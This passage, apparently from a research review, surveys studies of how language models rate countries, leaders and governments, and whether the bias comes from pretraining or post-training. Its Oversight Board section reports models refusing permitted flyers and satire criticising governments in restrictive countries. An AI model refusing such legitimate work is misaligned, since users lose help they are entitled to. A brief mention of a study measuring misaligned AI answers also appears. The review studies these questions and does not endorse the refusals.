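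A recent method of correcting for underreported war deaths could improve counts of abuses in training data. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed the people who compile a leading database of war deaths. They combined the answers with a statistical model to estimate a range of plausible death tolls for each recorded toll and type of violence. Researchers who count reports of harassed journalists in a corpus could similarly estimate how many cases went unreported. They would need people who know how much goes unreported in each country, but that knowledge is hardest to find where the press is least free.

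## Whether models prefer autocracies to democracies overall

A model can rate free countries too low and still rank them well above closed ones. If experts give a free country 85 points out of 100 and a closed one 25, and a model gives them 60 and 15, the model rates both countries too low but ranks them in the right order.

Loaiza and colleagues' results have this pattern. The average order of free and closed countries would reverse only if the slope of the gap against the experts' scores were steeper than −1, and even Falcon's was only −0.67. Individual pairs of countries can still swap places, but the finding is not evidence that models prefer autocracies.

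A broader questionnaire produced a different pattern of errors. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) asked two models 54 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries. GPT-4o rated about 80% of the countries as less democratic than V-Dem's experts did, by an average of 0.28 points on scales such as 0 to 4. Llama 3.1 rated 97% of them as more democratic, by half a point. Both models nearly matched the experts in countries where the experts agreed with one another, which tended to be rich democracies such as Denmark and Switzerland.

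GPT-4o was harshest mostly on poorer and less democratic countries, the reverse of what Loaiza and colleagues found. Llama could not have overrated Denmark by much, because Denmark is already near the top of most scales, but GPT-4o could have underrated it by a lot and hardly did. If a critical press lowered the ratings of all democracies, it should have lowered Denmark's.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the task with newer models. GPT-6 Luna's answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' answers, no better than GPT-4o's, and Qwen3.8-27B's averaged 0.59. Correlation can't show whether a model is too harsh overall, because a model that placed every answer one step too low would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Weidmann and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each country, across questions, so it measures whether a model can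 distinguish a country's strengths from its weaknesses, not whether it ranks countries correctly. V-Dem's published scores may also have been in the newer models' training data.

### Scores for leaders

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) is the widest audit of leaders, covering 197 countries. It asked eight models 39 questions about each country's leader, in English and Mandarin. It adapted the questions from opinion surveys, which ask, for example, whether people approve of a leader's handling of the economy. The answers gave each leader a score from −1 to +1.

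All eight models scored democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones in both English and Mandarin. The average scores in English were 0.11 for democratic leaders and −0.07 for authoritarian ones. In Mandarin they were 0.21 and 0.10. The gap was smaller in Mandarin for six of the eight models, but scores for democratic leaders usually rose too, so part of the change reflects higher scores for leaders in general.

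These differences are small. The English one is about a quarter of a step on the four-step answer scale. Some questions may also favour strong rulers whatever a model's politics, since even a critic could agree that a dictator "can get things done". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 refused so many questions that their figures are less reliable than the other models'.

A leader's type of government doesn't explain every score. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral all rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky positively in March 2025, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Every model except DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping negatively. Trump's low score is one of the few results here that fit Loaiza and colleagues' explanation, because a free press had published much criticism of him. The score could also reflect a left-leaning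 bias or a negative assessment of his record.

The audit distinguishes absolute bias, which compares leaders within one model, from relative bias, which compares different models' scores for the same leader. DeepSeek had a relative bias towards Xi because it scored him higher than the Western models did, but it consistently rated Macron above him. All four models rated Russia and China lowest among the countries and regions tested, and DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest.

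The researchers also tested whether a favourable view of a leader makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard each leader, on a scale from 1 to 5, then asked how far they agreed with misleading statements. Some were flattering, such as that Putin rides bears, and others were hostile, such as that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. A more favourable assigned view made both models agree more with flattering statements and usually less with hostile ones. The effect on hostile statements was much weaker in GPT-4o, and DeepSeek rejected the attacks on Xi and Macron whatever view the researchers assigned.

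The researchers suspect that safeguards against abusive content block hostile propaganda more effectively than flattering propaganda. But the researchers assigned the favourable views themselves, so the test shows only that a model can act consistently with an instruction, not that DeepSeek's milder view of Xi makes it more likely to accept false claims about China. The test also used only one flattering and one hostile statement per leader, on very different subjects. The hostile statement about Macron, for instance, was a false claim about Brigitte Macron's gender.

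### Authoritarian statements and role models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also measured general attitudes using the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists published in 1950 to detect authoritarian leanings in people. One reads "An insult to our honor should always be punished." The models rated their agreement from 1 to 6, so the midpoint was 3.5. In English, all eight models averaged below the midpoint, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowest at 1.89. All scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score, 3.86 in Mandarin.

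In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) criticise the F-scale as an early, contested measure of authoritarianism that later ones have largely replaced. They tested 17 models in English on 15 questionnaires and a set of practical tasks. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers on the questionnaires, but they expressed authoritarian views much less often in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics.

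The country where a model was built did not predict its answers. When models responded to the questionnaires in their own words, YandexGPT had the lowest rate of authoritarian answers (15%) and GigaChat had the highest (79%), though both are Russian. Many of the questionnaire statements concern obedience, punishment and tradition. A model could agree that children need discipline without favouring any autocratic government, so these tests are weak evidence about how it judges countries.

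The result that looks most like a preference for autocrats came from a question that doesn't mention politics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the models to name role models for 222 nationalities. About 38% of the names in English and 45% in Mandarin were political figures. Of those political figures, 35.9% in English and 42.0% in Mandarin were authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Authoritarian figures therefore made up about 14% of all names in English and 19% in Mandarin.

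History explains at least some of this, because a country that has rarely held free elections has few democratic leaders to name. In countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the politicians named were authoritarian. The scoring rules were also strict. Another language model classified each figure and was told to count anyone in a government without multiparty elections as authoritarian, which would put a medieval king in the same category as Assad.

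The models may also take "role model" to mean someone famous. In a test covering 20 countries, adding a definition of a positive role model reduced DeepSeek's share of authoritarian politicians in English from 33% to 19%. But it barely changed GPT-4o's share in English, and Llama's share in Mandarin rose slightly. Asking for famous people produced shares between 44% and 78%. The looser meaning probably accounts for some of the autocrats, but models still named some when the question clearly asked for people worth imitating.

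### Choosing between countries

The most varied set of tests concerns the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3 five tasks based on 722 Security Council records. They defined an unbiased answer for each task so they could count departures from it as favourable or unfavourable to a country.

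| Task | Unbiased answer | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two countries is more uncooperative or irresponsible | A ranking based on the countries' votes | China ranked worse than its votes in six of eight areas of the council's work, and the UK better in at least six |
| Rank the five countries as contributors or worst actors on a topic | A ranking based on votes | China ranked worse in at least six of seven topic areas, and the US better in at least six |
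| Vote on a failed draft resolution as a country's representative | The country's real vote | The UK, the US and France too supportive in every model; China and Russia far too opposed in GPT-4o-mini only |
| Guess which country vetoed a resolution that in fact passed | None of the five | Three models mostly named Russia; GPT-4o-mini mostly named the US |
| Write neutral headlines about a failed draft | Equal similarity to headlines that portray a country as supportive and as opposed | Slightly unfavourable to Russia and favourable to France in every model |

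Most of these results are unfavourable to China and Russia and favourable to the three Western democracies, but there are clear exceptions. In the simulated votes, three of the four models portrayed China as slightly more supportive than it had been. GPT-4o-mini attributed about 60% of the imaginary vetoes to the US and 37% to Russia, whereas Mistral attributed 89% to Russia.

Much of the apparent bias against China depends on how Choi and colleagues defined an unbiased answer. Their rankings came from votes on failed draft resolutions, which put China first in six of the seven topic areas, including human rights. A model that ranked China second on human rights would therefore count as biased against it, and no answer could count as biased in its favour. The votes put Russia last in five of the eight areas of the council's work, so the models could not rank it any lower there.

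The simulated votes also tend to present some countries more favourably than others. A model that always predicted a vote in favour would look most biased towards whichever country had voted against the most drafts. Ten elected members of the council, including Japan, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, were mostly predicted to be too supportive, and their results did not show the split seen between the Western powers and China and Russia. These ten countries rarely voted against anything, so the test could not reveal much bias against them. Naming Russia as the likely vetoer may be a sensible guess based on its record rather than prejudice.

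In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) wrote rival national accounts of 109 disputed historical events, such as the First Opium War, and asked four models which account was correct. The models could also answer that both were equally correct or both misleading. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 81% of the time, and GigaChat, a Russian model, did so 71% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick often called the two accounts equally correct.

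GPT-4o-mini also chose the American account over the British one 76% of the time, which suggests that it favoured the US rather than democracies in general. The main test did not identify which country each account belonged to. When the researchers added that information, GigaChat's choice of the American account over the Chinese one fell from 71% to 14%, and it usually called them equally correct. Its original choices must therefore have come from the accounts' content or wording rather than the country's name.

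The US–China comparison covers only 14 events, with each question asked three times. Salnikov and colleagues did not establish which account of each event was more accurate, so an even split is not necessarily the right result. They also used language models to draft some of the accounts.

A cleaner test changes only the country. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) described two mundane policies to models: a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The models scored each from 0 to 100 after reading that the US, the EU, China or Russia supported it.

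| Model | Backed by US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, score with a reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Because the policies were identical, the name of the backer must have caused the differences. When the prompt asked for a reason, DeepSeek's pattern was much like the Western models', but Gemini's penalties for China and Russia shrank. An audit that collects only numbers could therefore miss a bias that appears in explained answers, or find a larger bias than explained answers would show. Chupilkin ran each combination only ten times and tested only two policies. Both involved shared digital systems, where trust in the backer is a reasonable concern.

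### Open answers about 15 countries

People rarely ask a chatbot for a score out of 100, so open answers are closer to ordinary use. The Media and Journalism Research Center asked eight free chatbots for short descriptions of 30 sensitive topics, and experts scored the answers from 1 to 5. Answers about Egypt averaged 4.38 for accuracy, as high as any country's. On elections in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, the chatbots usually described the authoritarian system correctly but often left out practices such as disqualifying candidates and jailing challengers.

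Such omissions could make a closed country look milder than it is, but the chatbots also left out bad news about democracies. On Romania's health service, they mostly omitted the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate domestic coverage. Loaiza and colleagues expect this kind of critical reporting to count heavily against free countries. By contrast, several chatbots described Egypt's persecution of LGBTQ+ people in detail. The centre attributes this to decades of work by human rights groups and foreign reporters, so a subject can be well documented even where the local press can't cover it.

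The experts judged the answers for accuracy, balance and neutrality, not for approval of a government. The prompts also asked for brief, neutral paragraphs, which leave little room to mention scandals in any country.

### The task, the language and the model's origin

| Source | What the models gave | Language | Origin of the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Scores and names | English, Mandarin | US, China, France | Democratic leaders scored higher, by less in Mandarin |
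| *Do language models favor their home countries?* | Scores | English, Chinese | US, China, France | Russia and China lowest |
| Choi and colleagues | Choices, votes and headlines | English | US, China, France | Western powers mostly favoured |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Choice of account | English | US, China, Russia | US often favoured, with many ties |
| Einwiller and colleagues | Agreement, choices and open writing | English | US, EU, China, Russia | Fewer authoritarian views in realistic writing |
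| Media and Journalism Research Center | Open descriptions | English and local languages | US, China | Mostly neutral, with details missing |

Models showed a preference most clearly when they had to give a number or pick a country. Preferences were harder to find when the models wrote freely. Choi and colleagues' headlines leaned only slightly, and Einwiller and colleagues' writing tasks drew few authoritarian views. A forced choice may reveal a leaning that free writing doesn't show, or it may create one by ruling out the answer "it depends".

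A model's country of origin is a poorer guide to which countries it favors. DeepSeek gives China and Xi higher scores than Western models do, but GigaChat, a Russian model, often chose the American account of history, and the French model Mistral rated Macron no higher than other models did. Every audit covers only one or two models from most countries, so a difference between a Chinese model and an American one may come from the companies that built them rather than from their countries.

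The language of the question shifts answers more regularly, as Waight and colleagues also found when they compared 37 countries. In the broadest test of language, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The balance score was the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and could range from −100 to 100.

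The balance favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic. It was −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. When Chupilkin matched languages to countries, the balance favoured Ukraine less where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and more where countries gave more aid to Ukraine for their size (−0.71 across 41 donors).

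These correlations suggest that models pick up local opinion from text in each language, but Chupilkin did not trace any training text. Part of the pattern could also arise because models understand some languages poorly. A model that can barely read a language might agree about equally with both sides, which would bring its balance closer to zero and make it look more sympathetic to Russia. Software translated the statements, and languages such as Sango have far less text online than the languages of Ukraine's main donors. The models' strong lean towards Ukraine when tested in Russian is harder to explain this way, since there is plenty of Russian text to learn from.

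### Negative news about Russia and China

None of these audits found a general bias against democracies. The closest results are the authoritarian leaders named as role models and Llama's F-scale score in Mandarin. But the two models that named Castro or agreed with stern proverbs still gave democratic leaders higher scores than autocrats. When the audits compared Western democracies directly with Russia and China, the models mostly favoured the democracies.

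Critical news could be part of the reason. Foreign reporters cover Russia and China heavily, whatever the two governments let their own press publish. In Hafner-Burton and Ron's count of articles about human rights abuses in two Western magazines, China ranked first and the Soviet Union and Russia second. If models absorb the tone of such coverage, they could be harsher on these two countries than on autocracies that few journalists visit. Loaiza and colleagues propose the same mechanism, in which critical text lowers a country's standing, but here it would work against two autocracies instead of against free countries.

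The reasons models gave in Chupilkin's policy test fit this account. When China or Russia backed a policy, the models wrote about surveillance, data security and ulterior motives, but they wrote that American or European backing "adds credibility". However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its score, and the models could have learned these concerns from government reports or court cases as easily as from newspapers.

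Favourable coverage may work the same way. *Do language models favor their home countries?* suggests that DeepSeek rates Macron highly partly because Chinese media praised his 2023 visit to Beijing. The paper does not check this against DeepSeek's training data.

Models may also rate Russia and China low because of what those governments have done. An accurate model would score Russia below France on human rights even if newspapers covered the two countries in the same tone. We can't tell from the leaders' scores whether a model judged them fairly, because no audit supplied a correct score for Putin or Macron. The policy test is a better check of fairness because the policies were identical, but a backer's record can be a fair reason for caution about shared security systems.

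Comparing autocracies with one another would separate the effect of news from that of the type of government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues already have scores for the leaders of nearly every country. If autocrats whom the foreign press criticises heavily scored well below equally repressive ones it ignores, coverage would be a likely cause. If both groups scored about the same, the models would seem to be responding to how the leaders govern.

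## Whether the pattern comes from training text or from post-training

A chatbot that declines to write anything critical of Thailand's king could give the same reply for any of four reasons. Its training text may contain little such criticism, because Thai law punishes people for it. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid insulting heads of state. A separate filter may have blocked the request before the model could answer. Or the wording of the request may have suggested that the user was in Thailand and risked arrest.

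The right remedy depends on the cause. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Tang (2026) reports that Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School suggested developers stop treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent voices. That would do little about a pattern the model learned in post-training.

The form of a refusal can suggest whether it comes from post-training. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to requests for information about political figures. About 3.3% were refusals. They attributed error messages and identical stock replies to filters outside the model, and refusals in varied wording to fine-tuning, a part of post-training. They also looked for silent omissions, where a model left out details that most other models mentioned.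 This method can't detect an omission that all the models share.

### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines how willing models are to criticise governments. The Board is a panel of experts that rules on Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds. In March 2026 it sent requests in English from Australia to ten models from six companies. One of the models was Meta's, but Meta had no role in the research.

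The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each, it asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets: a leader by name, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It made each request five times.

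The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones. After the Board adjusted for differences between models, countries and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries. The margin of error runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
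|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, average | about 45% | about 66% |

The last row is calculated from the overall averages. Three of the models treated the two groups of countries almost identically. Google made both Gemini models and presumably trained them on similar web text, but only Gemini 3 Pro refused more often for restrictive countries. This suggests that the difference comes from post-training, though Google has not published the training data that could confirm it.

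Local law doesn't explain all the refusals either. Taiwan is in the permissive group but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. Models may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because China claims it.

The refusals also varied a lot between leaders. The next table shows how often three of the models refused, out of five requests for a flyer about each leader.

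| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |
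| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused to criticise Erdoğan, stating that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote every flyer about Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. DeepSeek-V3 cited Saudi law, the safety of people linked to the flyer and interference in sovereign states. Other replies gave no reason. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused.

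Almost every model that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that someone would carry the flyer there and might be arrested. The Board worries that people in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia will get less help, but its prompts did not describe a protest in Brisbane. Asking for the same flyer for a march in Australia would show how much of the difference comes from concern for protesters' safety.

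The Board says it cannot determine whether the cause is biases in the training data, the combined effects of several post-training methods, deliberate restrictions, or some mixture of these. It had switched off the cloud providers' content filters, which makes an outside filter an unlikely explanation. With those filters off, Llama 4 Maverick still often replied only "I can't help with that", so a stock reply doesn't prove there is a filter, contrary to the assumption in Noels and colleagues' method. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the results.

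### Why a refusal is not approval

The Board also asked the models whether each target had done a good job, whether the user should support it and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence, with little difference between the groups.

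When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Their answers on whether a government had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups.

These results seem to conflict, but they can be consistent, because someone who thinks a government is brutal has more reason to warn people against protesting. For example, Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and nearly always cited human rights, yet it advised against protesting in all five restrictive countries. Across the ten models, 57% of the answers against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries.

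DeepSeek's answers about China look more like approval. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China favourably, including those on performance and support, where the user's safety is hardly an issue. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China but only 2% of those about Turkey, so a general reluctance to criticise strict governments can't explain its answers about China.

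The opinion results exclude refusals, so the models that answered most often influenced them most. Llama and Grok accounted for most of the difference on support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models for most of the difference on protest.

None of this shows how the same models would rate press freedom. Loaiza and colleagues had models pick from a list of lettered answers, and a model that won't write a flyer about Xi could still pick the worst answer to every question about China's press.

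### Changing the training text

To show that training text causes a slant, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They gave separate copies of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then measured the copies' responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

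The copies' scores generally shifted toward the political leaning of their new training text, but most shifted only a little. Training on news changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points and its economic score by 0.90, while training on Reddit text changed them by 1.60 and 0.61. The most striking change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

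So partisan news could shift a model's politics, but the average change was small, at less than one point on a 20-point scale. Feng and colleagues varied the news by political side rather than by how negative it was, and their models had not been through the post-training that modern assistants get. In a later experiment with scripted Chinese news, Waight and colleagues found a much clearer shift in Llama 2, but they did not vary the amount of criticism either.

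A model may learn a judgement from text that doesn't state it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on people's reactions to situations and then tested the underlying beliefs. In six models, answers to test items outside the training text shifted by 14 to 23 points on average. Removing the items most similar to the training text made little difference. A model might therefore learn a low opinion of a government from many exasperated comments, even if few of them say that the government is bad. This is a guess, because the experiment was not about countries.

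The same work also found that, in six of ten models, the most common belief changed depending on whether the prompt told the model to answer as a person, told it to answer as an assistant or gave it no role.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the experiment needed to answer the question about news. It varied how much of the pre-training text portrayed AI systems behaving well or badly, then gave every version of the model identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers (broadly, those an AI with bad aims might give) 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on the ordinary corpus. Since the post-training was the same, the difference must have come from the pre-training text.

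The version trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. One possible reason is that a model that has seen more bad behaviour is easier to correct in post-training. News about countries may work quite differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that more negative text always produces a more negative assistant.

### The same model before and after post-training

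Another approach is to compare a base model, which has had only pre-training, with the assistant its developer made from it. Both learned from the same corpus, so post-training must account for any difference between them. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven such pairs of open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

The researchers wrote short accounts of incidents between two countries. In one, a country's military aircraft strays over the border and the other country shoots it down. They asked the model two questions about each incident: which country had acted more justifiably, and which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles, and measured the probability that the model gave to each answer. Their main analysis included only the 31 of 79 scenarios where the two questions usually produced consistent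 preferences.

The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its base version was close to neutral on China, with odds of about 0.9 to 1 in China's favour, while the odds for the post-trained assistant were about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

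Seven pairs are too few to establish a general rule. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. The seventh pair, from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved slightly against China.

Qwen favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, and disfavoured Bretherland, an invented country with an English-sounding one. Facts learned about China therefore can't fully explain its preference.

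How the question was asked still had a large effect. When Qwen explained itself in a sentence or two before answering, its odds of favouring China fell from about 18:1 to about 2:1, and its actual choices were almost evenly split. An instruction to be neutral weakened the preference without removing it. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the question was in French.

The evidence in Bladon and Bent's paper is weaker than its title suggests. A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. Mistral's base version gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. A base model could therefore have a preference that the test doesn't detect. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a bias or reveals an existing one.

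*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put example answers in the prompt to give base models a pattern to follow when answering questions about party politics. Training the model to follow instructions reversed the direction of its bias on some questions, most clearly on state security. But the measure of bias partly reflects how accurately a model predicts people's answers, so a reversal may come partly from a change in accuracy rather than in political view.

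In Olmo 3, by contrast, Ceron and colleagues found that the political lean was already present before post-training. The Olmo models' stances correlated at about 0.92 with those in their pre-training data and at 0.93 to 0.96 with those in their post-training data. But both sets of data leaned the same way on all eight issues, so these correlations can't show which set had more influence.

The two studies may disagree because they cover different subjects. The web is full of opinions on welfare and migration, but it contains nothing about an imaginary air incident between Canada and Indonesia. Questions about a country's press are more like questions about welfare and migration, because a model can draw on text about the subject. A base model that is neutral about an imaginary incident could still have learned that a country's editors face pressure.

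Post-training perhaps explains home-country favouritism better than it explains the general underrating of press freedom. The six models Loaiza and colleagues tested came from companies in four countries, and all six underrated press freedom on average. If each company's post-training only favoured its own country, the models would not all rate the rest of the world too low. Post-training could still explain the underrating if companies teach their models similar habits, such as suspicion of governments or a reluctance to choose the best answer on a scale.

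### What models keep when they retell a story

A model could also add its own negativity when it summarises a balanced source. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to shorten a story, then shorten its own summary, and so on for three rounds. In one story, a woman flying to Australia was moved to business class (a positive event) and sat near a man with a nasty cold (a negative one).

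ChatGPT kept a larger share of the negative details than of the positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. It also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. One such detail in the original was that a man took an old woman's bag, which could mean he was helping her or robbing her. In a separate test with product reports, ChatGPT was far more likely to keep warnings of danger than other statements. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single request is enough to produce the effect.

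People make similar choices when they retell these stories. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model learned the habit from human writing, but they did not examine its training data. They used one story to compare positive and negative events and ran it five times, so the 12-point figure may not apply to other texts.

Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, tended to soften negative writing instead. For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote five posts about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion, and ran each post through 100 separate chains of 100 retellings by the model. On a tone scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the disgusted post rose from 1.0 to 4.1 on average and the angry post from 1.3 to 2.2. The joyful and hopeful posts barely changed.

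Anger remained the main emotion in 94% of the final versions of the angry post, but disgust remained the main emotion in only 4% of the final versions of the disgusted post. When the model then rewrote the angry texts for a human reader, the share that were still mainly angry fell to 59%, and most of the rest became hopeful. The disgust result is relevant here because that post condemned an employer on moral grounds, which probably makes it the most similar of the five to an outraged report about a government.

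The newer results don't directly contradict the older ones. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated the tone of the whole text, used a different model and did not ask for a shorter version. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that ChatGPT kept a story's emotions stable, and suggests that a model may keep certain negative details while inventing other material that balances them.

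Retelling can remove facts as well as change tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested retelling on a news article about a plan to renovate libraries. On average, about a third of its facts survived 100 retellings, and only 1% of people who read a retold version could identify the councillor who had opposed the plan. A report about harassed journalists could similarly keep the accusation but lose the name of whoever made it.

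Retelling also matters for training, because developers now include a lot of synthetic text in their corpora. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) raises the possibility that biases too small to see in one output build up when models work from other models' writing. Even so, a preference for negative details would do little to turn models against free countries in particular. Suppose half the details written about an open country are critical, compared with a quarter for a closed one. If a model keeps 40% of critical details and 28% of favourable ones, the critical share rises to 59% for the open country and 32% for the closed one. Both countries look worse, but the difference between them grows only from 25 to about 27 percentage points.

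### An experiment that could separate the causes

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether critical news lowers a model's rating of a country. The experiment would require training models on two corpora that differ only in how much of the news about certain countries is critical.

1. Choose about 40 countries, half of them free according to experts, and divide them at random into two groups with equal numbers of free and closed countries.
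2. In corpus A, make 40% of the news about the first group critical and 10% of the news about the second. In corpus B, do the reverse.
3. Replace articles instead of adding them, so that each country has the same amount of news in both corpora. A report that a minister threatened an editor could take the place of one about the same ministry's budget.
4. Remove press freedom rankings and articles that quote them, since a model could otherwise copy the answers.
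5. Train several models from scratch on each corpus, because two training runs on the same text can turn out differently.
6. Ask the base models about every country, with example answers in the prompt. Then give all the models identical post-training and ask again.

Each country would then serve as its own comparison:

effect of critical news = country's score with 40% critical news − its score with 10%

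The country's real record, wealth and fame would be the same for both values in the subtraction. Several combinations of results before and after post-training are possible. The numbers here are invented.

| Effect before post-training | Effect after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −8 points | −8 points | Critical news lowers ratings, and post-training leaves the effect alone |
| −8 points | −1 point | Critical news lowers ratings, but post-training removes most of the effect |
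| 0 | −8 points | The text left a trace that only became visible after post-training |
| 0 | 0 | This much critical news makes no measurable difference |

The third result would answer the question that Bladon and Bent had to leave open. All the models would have had the same post-training, so a difference that appeared only after post-training would still have to come from the training text. Repeating the last stage with a second company's post-training method would show how much the answer depends on the method.

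The questions should also separate knowledge from willingness to speak. Researchers could ask a model whether a country's licensing process is transparent and whether its government deserves support, then ask it to write a flyer criticising the country's leader. If critical news changed only the first answer, it would have affected what the model believes about the country but not what it agrees to write.

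Such an experiment would probably have to use small models, which may learn from news differently than large ones do. An easier first step would be to ask Loaiza and colleagues' questions of open models that have both a base and an assistant version, such as Qwen 2.5. That would show whether the underrating exists before post-training, though not which text produced it.

The size of the effect would matter as much as its existence. On Loaiza and colleagues' pooled line, models' ratings are about 15 points further below the experts' for a country that experts score at 85 than for one they score at 25. If the effect were proportional and ten extra percentage points of critical news lowered a rating by one point, the two countries' shares of critical news would have to differ by 150 percentage points to explain that gap, which is impossible. If the same increase lowered a rating by five points,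 a difference of 30 percentage points would be enough, and researchers could check for that by counting articles in an open corpus.
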